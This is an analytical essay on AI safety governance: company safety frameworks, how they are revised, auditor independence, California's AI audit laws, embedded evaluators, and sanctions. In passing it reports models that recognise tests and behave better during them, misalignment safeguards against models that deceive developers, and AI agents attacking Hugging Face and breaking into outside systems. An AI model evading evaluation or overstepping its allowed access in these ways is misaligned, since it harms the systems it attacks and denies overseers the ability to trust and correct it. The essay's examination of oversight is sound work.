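Ratings that draw on wider evidence can reach different results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, because Meta's document made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct beyond the frameworks.

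A regulator shouldn't set a pass mark for the total score, because a company could raise its total by building awareness of risk into daily work while its promises about testing stayed vague. Nvidia scored 75 per cent on that criterion but only 16 per cent overall. Scores on individual criteria are more useful because they show which promises need rewriting.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law.

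The disputed clause concerns safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes them as safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project reads the clause to mean that a High cybersecurity rating is enough to require these safeguards. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

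OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law with*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report.

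Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the clause didn't look ambiguous to him. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber ability, but adds "probably". This favours the Midas Project's reading, though the "probably" gives some support to OpenAI's claim that the text left room for doubt.

Even on OpenAI's reading, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had complied. OpenAI concedes that it cannot definitively measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The published evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for the previous Codex model, which OpenAI wrote suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges that the security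 laboratory Irregular used to test whether it could plan and carry out attacks in several stages.

OpenAI also handled inconclusive evidence differently on the two questions. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that rating out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because the tests hadn't demonstrated that ability. The framework would be easier to check if it specified what the company must do when the evidence is inconclusive.

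California's Attorney General could sue for penalties, and a court would have to decide what the clause meant and whether OpenAI had followed it. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project can publicise its reading of the clause but can't impose it. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune.

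If a company can write a vague clause and choose its meaning after testing a model, it can weaken the rule without announcing a change. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified the clause before the release. A legislature could encourage developers to clarify clauses early by telling courts to interpret ambiguous ones against the developer that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance contracts. It could also let developers ask a regulator for a ruling before release, which would give honest companies some certainty.

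A court would also have to know which documents SB 53 makes binding, because OpenAI now has both a *Frontier Governance Framework* and a Preparedness Framework. Requiring each developer to name its binding documents would easily remove that uncertainty.

### Revisions that remove the details

Developers have good reasons to revise their rules as they learn more. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the company's framework a "living document". But some revisions by other developers have removed the details that an outsider would need to check the rules.

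Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to include a figure (for example, twice the rate of progress between 2020 and 2024). The next version of its framework refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three review councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company.

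The timing of a revision can also raise doubts. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor. It brought the standard into effect that month.

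Neither case proves that a company changed a rule to escape it. A draft is not a commitment, and a company may find that it set a threshold in the wrong place. But *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, which tracks such changes, concludes that commitments seem not to hold when they conflict with a release. The group is a critic of the companies, and each of its cases should be examined individually, but regulators should be most suspicious of a change made just as the rule starts to constrain the company.

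### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy contained the best-known promise in any framework. The policy said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

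The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep or improve its existing safeguards and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It will also publish safety goals, but these are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and that Anthropic's are weaker. This second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and warns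 that it will often have too little to be sure.

Anthropic's main reason is that restraint by one company may not make the world safer. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic also says that a single company may be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

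The old pledge may also have distorted Anthropic's judgement. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing a threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Regulators that rely on a company's test results therefore need to consider that a stricter promise can make those results less trustworthy.

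Critics reply that a promise is worthless if a company drops it when competition makes it hard to keep. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One critic answered that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

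The written pledge had been weaker than employees' statements or its main text alone suggested. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, in 2024, added a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to think that honesty was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They value the new risk reports but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public versions. They also worry that other developers will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

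Version 3.0 is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a risk report appears on time, whereas outsiders had little chance of knowing whether Anthropic should have paused under the old policy. But it replaces a pledge to stop and reduce a risk with a duty that is mainly to report it. Anthropic's candour is a reason to believe its future statements, but a regulator that had recognised the old policy should not have automatically given the new one the same legal weight.

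California is different because Anthropic addresses SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Removing the pledge from that policy therefore did not by itself change the company's framework under state law. The separation also means that the pledge, though well known, may never have been legally enforceable there.

### Clauses about competitors

Like Anthropic, other developers tie their safeguards to those of other companies. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a threat possible.

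Clauses that let a developer match a less careful rival can lower safeguards across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose three developers each require twenty days of outside testing, and each has such a clause. One runs short of time and cuts its testing to five days, so the other two may do the same. All three could still claim to be following their frameworks, and none could return to twenty days without accepting a delay that its rivals avoid.

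Developers have reason to worry about fixed thresholds. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's point that these could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. However, a regulator that recognises a competitor clause lets the least careful developer set the level of protection, even if that developer never joined the scheme. A company that needs relief should have to ask the regulator for it. A regulator with access to all the developers could compare their safeguards properly, and might act against the careless one instead.

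### Controlling revisions

A regulator could limit revisions in four main ways. They differ in how much they would have changed when Anthropic dropped its pledge.

| Remedy | Effect on Anthropic's dropped pledge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Critics could have objected before the change took effect | The company can ignore them |
| Published reasons | Little, because Anthropic explained itself at length | A good explanation doesn't undo a bad change |
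| Regulator's consent | The pledge would have stayed until the regulator agreed | Delay, and a regulator that may be too lenient |
| Fixed minimum | The pledge could have gone, but safeguards could not have fallen below a set level | Officials have to know where to set the level |

Current rules provide little advance notice of changes. SB 53 allows developers to publish a material change up to thirty days after making it, and Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Earlier notice would be a small burden on a developer in ordinary cases, and would give a regulator time to ask what a change means for upcoming models.

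Stated reasons for a change are most useful for telling whether a developer has learned something or is just loosening its rules. Google DeepMind might have had a good reason for removing its figure for AI research, such as a problem with measuring the rate, but outsiders have to guess unless it states that reason.

Requiring a regulator's consent to changes is a stronger safeguard but could be slow. If the regulator had to approve every edit, as the Federal Trade Commission does for children's privacy programmes, that would delay improvements too. One example is the change Anthropic made soon after version 3.0 of its safety framework, which gave its independent trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. A better rule would let developers tighten their promises immediately and require consent only for loosening them.

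The regulator would still face unclear cases. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording could make the threshold stricter for some models and weaker for others. In such cases, the developer should have to show that the new wording protects people at least as well as the old, and seek the regulator's consent if it can't. Setting a deadline for the regulator to answer would limit the delay.

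A fixed minimum doesn't depend on a regulator's willingness to refuse a particular company, so it is valuable when political pressure is high. It works best where people already know what good practice looks like. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the best provisions on preventing model theft together scored 74 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow established cybersecurity methods to prevent theft but have no equivalent for misuse. Officials could therefore write a minimum for security sooner than one for misuse, where a detailed rule might soon be out of date.

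All four remedies would work better if a loosened promise applied only to models whose evaluation begins after the change. A developer could then correct a badly set threshold for future models, but it couldn't lower the standard for a model after seeing that model's test results. If keeping the old promise had become dangerous, for example because it required a test that was no longer safe to run, the regulator could allow an exception and publish its reasons.

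## Who checks compliance

A developer can write a perfectly clear promise of twenty days' outside testing and then stop after five. Somebody has to compare the promise with the contracts and test records, and a regulator will usually want that person to be independent of the developer. "Independent" can refer to at least four things:

- who appoints the checker
- who pays the checker
- what the checker may see
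- who may read the findings

A scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a regulator should ask about each separately.

### How each kind of independence can fail

Suppose a developer hires three teams to test its safeguards. Two fail to get past them, and the third succeeds and writes a damning report. If the developer also chooses next year's testers, it can rehire only the two that failed. Its managers may do this in good faith, because they remember the third team as slow and hard to work with.

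Payment can cause the same problem even if the developer didn't choose the auditor. Suppose a regulator assigns an auditor that charges the developer $2 million a year, and the developer may end the contract after any audit. An auditor that hopes to stay for five years has $8 million of future fees at stake when it writes its first report. That can affect how it describes a borderline result, even if nobody offers a bribe.

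Even an auditor that the regulator chose and paid could miss a serious breach if it saw too little. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its public release, and the risk also depends on things that testing the model doesn't cover, such as whether the company monitors every copy in use. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to do so from inside the companies, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports that conclusion.

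Finally, an auditor with full access may share its findings with almost nobody. The nuclear industry's inspectors, for instance, kept their ratings of the Peach Bottom plant confidential. One compromise is to give the regulator the full report and the public a summary, as Illinois does for AI audits under SB 315.

### Pollution audits, hospitals and aircraft

Governments have relied on private checkers in other fields for a long time, and three cases show how much the arrangements matter.

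The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose results Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were above it.

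The economists and the regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so they did not depend on the plants for work. Other technicians later repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors' reports were much more accurate than those in the comparison group, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

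Because the experiment assigned plants at random, it is strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. It is harder to tell which rules were responsible, since the auditors' source of pay changed at the same time as a second team began checking their work. The rules would be harder to copy for AI. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two good teams can spend twenty days attacking the same safeguards and get different results. Assigning auditors at random also requires a fair number of auditors who can all do the job. The basic lesson probably still applies, because an AI auditor who needs a developer's goodwill to get more work has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

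US regulators accept private inspections of hospitals in place of their own. A hospital must meet federal safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, will pay it. It can satisfy most of them by getting accreditation from a private body that the government has approved, such as the Joint Commission. A state agency inspects hospitals that don't get accredited this way. Hospitals that do can choose their accreditor, and they pay its fees.

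The government checks accreditors' work by having state inspectors visit a sample of accredited hospitals soon after the accreditor has been there, and comparing the two sets of findings. In these validation surveys, inspectors have repeatedly found serious problems that the accreditors had not reported. Some of the gap may come from honest differences of judgement or from changes between the visits. Even so, the surveys give the government a way to notice a lenient accreditor that it would not have from reading the accreditors' own reports alone.

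A 2018 study in the *BMJ* compared privately accredited hospitals with hospitals inspected by state agencies and found that accreditation had no clear advantage in death rates. The study was observational, so differences between the hospitals' patients could have hidden a benefit. It doesn't show that inspection is useless, because both groups of hospitals were inspected, but it suggests that regulators shouldn't assume private accreditation will protect people better than public inspection. Even an observational study like this would be difficult for AI, because nobody can compare rates of catastrophe at audited and unaudited developers in the way that researchers can compare hospital deaths, which occur every year.

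The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on checkers who have access but lack independence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had the expertise and could see the designs, but Boeing paid them and its managers had power over their careers. Some reported pressure from managers. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not fully understand the change. The software contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

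The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. Nor could the agency have employed enough engineers to check every part itself. The problem was that it had come to depend on the company to tell it which changes mattered. A government that relied on AI developers' own staff to certify their models would be in the same position. Outside evaluators are better placed because the developer doesn't employ them, but a regulator still needs enough staff of its own to ask about changes nobody has mentioned.

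### What SB 813 gave up

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. The March 2025 version of one of them, SB 813, would have created a safe harbour by letting the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence in court unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct.

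The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), found serious gaps in this plan. The Attorney General had to consider whether a certifier was independent of the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold for independence. Each certifier would audit its own independence every year and report the result. The Attorney General could refuse or revoke a designation but could not modify a certifier's plan, and had to designate at least one body. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, estimated that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were qualified. With so few applicants and a duty to accept one, the Attorney General would have had little bargaining power.

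The bill lost most of its legal force over the next eighteen months. The table draws on that analysis, the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the final text.

| Version | Public body in charge | Legal effect of certification or audit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Defence against claims for injury or damage |
| Later amendment | Attorney General, who would also write rules on conflicts of interest | Court presumes reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise |
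| June 2026 | New state commission, which would also write safety standards | None |
| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

Under the first version, the developer whose two-day test failed to stop a biological attack could probably have used a certificate to defeat the victims' lawsuit, however weak the test. The later amendment would have let the victims win if they could prove that the developer had been careless, which would have been hard without access to its records. Under the law as passed, the developer can show the court a favourable audit and the victims can challenge it. This is the second-weakest kind of recognition, and it suits auditors whose quality nobody has yet established.

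The commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and a higher standard for developers that wanted to show they had gone further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for everything from health care to transport. The objection was fair given the commission's size, and the committee suggested more staff or expert working groups. The legislature kept the working groups but dropped the commission, so an auditor will have to choose its own standard or borrow one from an existing standards body.

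### What the two laws require

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law as passed. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for designating an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). At a minimum, it must consider whether the auditor:

- can assess an AI system's risks and explain its methods of measurement
- has staff with enough technical expertise
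- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- does not depend on the company's operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control

An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. But the auditor with $8 million of future fees at stake still has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire someone else the next year.

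The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must cover departures from proper standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence. Each year, an IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance that could affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes what it removed and why.

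SB 813 does not give an IVO the right to inspect anything at a developer, and it does not require anyone to publish an IVO's findings. The annual report describes the IVO's methods, not its results. The bill also doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A developer that expects a bad report can therefore choose not to hire one, much as most large British newspapers chose not to join the recognised press regulator.

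The other law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so auditing whether a developer had done so would probably require registration, but a general assessment of a model's dangers might not.

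The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific than those in SB 813. A registered auditor may not review a system that it materially helped to design or run. People working on an audit may not look for a job with the company until they have finished, and the auditor may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the same subject at the company in the previous twelve months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law lets them start as soon as the audit is over, which weakens the rule, because someone who hopes to work for the company can go easy on it during the audit without disclosing that hope. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards are exempt from these rules.

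AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence, although it doesn't entitle the auditor to any document. If a developer withheld its test records, the report would therefore have to mention the gap. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

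Together, the two laws mainly address the auditor's competence and personal conflicts of interest. The developer can still choose and pay the auditor, decide what to show it, and keep the report private.

Several California bills would have gone further by requiring independent audits. According to the Assembly committee, an early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it any materials it reasonably needed. The results would have gone to the Attorney General. The legislature removed that requirement, and it removed or failed to pass similar ones in other bills. By July 2026, California had not enacted any law requiring independent audits of AI systems.

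The committee thought the main obstacle had been the lack of rules about who may audit and to what standard. If so, SB 813 and AB 1405 make it easier for a later law to require audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects more requirements to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That seems early for California, where the criteria for IVOs may not exist until the end of 2027 and the registry may not open until a year later.

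### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The White House accord, which both companies signed later that month, calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator and doesn't specify what access they should have.

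Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two arrangements with the clearest published terms. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the OpenAI terms come from documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

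| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company computers, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Material outside the agreed selection |
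| Publication | Own findings, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits |
| Company's control | Narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Redactions of confidential information, and a say over what staff reveal |

Both arrangements go well beyond what California requires. Neither company can suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable, and both evaluators may tell readers that a redaction has weakened the evidence. If METR concluded that Anthropic had skipped a promised test, it could publish that conclusion, whereas an auditor under AB 1405 would have no duty to publish it.

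Apollo has less freedom over what it learns in conversation. It can publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company control over the evidence that an outsider is least likely to find in documents.

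Evaluators need employees who are willing to talk to them. Before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more careful around evaluators. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help, especially if the contract also protected the employees interviewed.

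Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms support his argument. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but for now it will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An employee who found something worrying in that run could also ask about the next one. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. That work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may grow.

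Evaluators' rights also vary widely at Anthropic. The company is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started at that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A regulator that asked only whether Anthropic had independent evaluators would not learn that METR and SecureBio have different rights.

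METR's freedom to publish also took some negotiation. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported days before the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks. A company that can negotiate these terms can try to renegotiate them later, perhaps after a report it dislikes. A law could prevent this by fixing the evaluator's rights in advance. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic proposed something similar in June. Its plan would require developers to give evaluators an unredacted risk report and answer their reasonable questions, and would leave evaluators generally free to publish anything that wasn't confidential.

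### The shortage of auditors

The largest practical obstacle is that few people can audit AI. Four trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told the legislature that the system for auditing AI was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. They were opposing AB 1405, so they had a reason to stress the difficulty, but Fathom, which wanted the opposite result, also counted only a handful of qualified bodies. Much depends on one nonprofit, METR, which now has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

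Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. Reviewers with employee-level access can therefore learn less than the term suggests, since nobody can read everything an employee is allowed to open. The problems that six people report are valuable to know about, but a regulator shouldn't assume they have approved whatever their report leaves out.

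Money could increase the supply of evaluators, though it may also weaken their independence. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and part of its business is helping companies and governments to use AI. It may well do careful work, but a firm with a large joint investment with the company it evaluates, and customers who want to use that company's products, has more to lose from a harsh report than a nonprofit does. A regulator that applied AB 1405's test would have to look closely at whether this business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's judgement.

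It would be better to charge every developer a fee and let a public body pay the auditors, as the central fund did in Gujarat. Anthropic suggested in its June plan either government funding or a pooled fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. With only a few qualified auditors, the public body couldn't meaningfully assign them at random, but it could still choose among them and limit how long each one stayed with the same developer.

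A shortage also makes it harder to punish a bad auditor. If California had three IVOs and ended the designation of one, developers might wait months for an audit, and that prospect could make the agency reluctant to act. The agency could reduce the problem by ordering an auditor to repeat poor work, or by suspending it only from the kind of audit it had done badly.

### Who checks the auditors

The White House accord lets the companies decide who checks their compliance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, and she wants other experts to review the auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules, but the accord's text supports her complaint.

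In California, the agency can remove an auditor from the AB 1405 registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The agency relies on complaints to find these cases. Anyone may report misconduct, and the auditor may not retaliate against employees who do. But the auditor and the developer know the most about a lenient audit, and both are usually happy with it, so the developer is much more likely to complain about an auditor that was too strict.

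Gujarat and Medicare both dealt with this by having someone repeat part of the work without waiting for a complaint. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by choosing one audit in ten at random and having a second team repeat the most important tests. Every auditor would then know that a missed failure might come to light. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would give the second team some of the material it needs. However, the law gives the agency express power to investigate only after a complaint, so the agency might need new regulations or an amendment to check audits routinely.

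The second team would also need access to the developer, which neither California law provides. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, comes closer by making large developers hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted records and staff. A federal centre would receive the results, refer violations for enforcement, and suspend or revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules. The centre would also test AI systems itself, so it would have some staff who could tell a good audit from a bad one. European data protection authorities have another useful power, which is to fine a code's monitoring body for failing to act against a member. California's agency can remove an auditor from its registry, but AB 1405 gives it no power to fine.

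## What makes a sanction credible

Suppose a second audit team finds that a developer promised twenty days of outside testing and stopped after five. If nothing then happens to the developer, it has little reason to finish the testing next time. The threat of a sanction changes that only if the threat is credible, which means passing two tests:

- **The firm's test:** the chance of paying the penalty, multiplied by its size, is greater than the gain from the breach.
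- **The enforcer's test:** imposing the penalty does not hurt the enforcer more than letting the breach pass.

A $1,000 fine is easy to impose, but a firm could gain more than that from a breach. Shutting the firm down would cost it more than it could gain from almost any breach, but officials may never dare to do it.

### What the firm stands to lose

Suppose the developer could earn an extra $200 million by cutting the tests short and releasing its model before a rival. A $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it, because even if the developer were certain to pay, it would still be $199 million ahead. A $900 million penalty would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 22 per cent, the point at which the expected penalty equals the $200 million gain.

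The developer pays only if somebody discovers the breach, the enforcer brings a case, and the case succeeds. If the probability is 50 per cent for each of the first two steps and 80 per cent for the third, the developer's chance of paying is only 20 per cent. It would expect to lose $180 million and gain $200 million, so it would still cut the tests short.

Discovering a violation may be the hardest step with AI. PYMNTS reports that when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, some of the targeted organisations never noticed. Outsiders have even less evidence to find when a developer leaves a test unfinished.

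The penalty in this calculation includes everything the breach costs the company, such as lost customers and legal fees. A small fine can therefore deter breaches if it comes with a damaging scandal.

A penalty deters a developer less from skipping safety tests if it might suffer the penalty even after completing them. Suppose the chance of losing $900 million is 40 per cent if the developer skips the tests and 25 per cent if it completes them. Skipping them raises the chance by only 15 percentage points, which adds $135 million to its expected losses. That is less than it gains by skipping them.

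The Cato Institute sees a risk of arbitrary punishment in the White House accord, because the text doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that breaks it. The government might impose a fine, or an effective ban through export controls like those it used against Anthropic. The accord also doesn't settle whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action. A company has less reason to keep its promises if officials can punish it for unrelated reasons.

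### What the enforcer stands to lose

A small industry body may be unable to afford to expel a member, however severe that penalty looks. For example, six developers might each pay $5 million a year to a body that inspects them and awards a safety seal. If one skips its tests and the other five expel it, they lose its fee and the seal no longer covers the whole industry. The expelled company can also keep selling its models without inspections, and the others expect it to take $60 million of business from them. Expulsion would therefore cost them $65 million.

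If they ignore the breach, they might lose $20 million through damage to the seal's reputation. The offender knows that they would rather forgive the breach.

Forgiveness could also encourage the other members to cheat. If the five expected that cheating to cost them another $50 million, ignoring the breach would cost $70 million in total, and expulsion would be slightly better. The decision would be much easier for a body with sixty members, because expelling one would not reduce its income or coverage much.

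Governments can have the same difficulty with companies they depend on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped the state move from a deficit to a surplus.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Voters elect him separately from the governor, so he doesn't have to balance the state budget, which would suffer if a company left. A lawsuit is also much less likely to drive a company away than a closure order is, so a state could pass the enforcer's test for lawsuits but fail it for closure orders.

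### Comparing the sanctions

An industry body can publish a breach, fine a member or expel it. The other sanctions below usually need the state.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the breach | Lost customers and staff, if they care | Very low |
| Contractual fine | The agreed amount | Low, unless the member leaves |
| Expulsion | Loss of the seal and of shared information | High in a small group |
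| Loss of a safe harbour | More exposure to lawsuits and penalties | Low if public rules already apply |
| Government order | Delayed or lost sales | High if many people depend on the model |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Lost government revenue | High if there are few other suppliers |
| Personal liability | Fines, bans or prison for managers | Moderate, because individual fault is hard to prove |

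Publication is the sanction that most easily passes the enforcer's test, though voluntary schemes that relied on peer pressure alone have often disappointed. The White House accord doesn't guarantee even this sanction, because companies don't have to publish their audit results.

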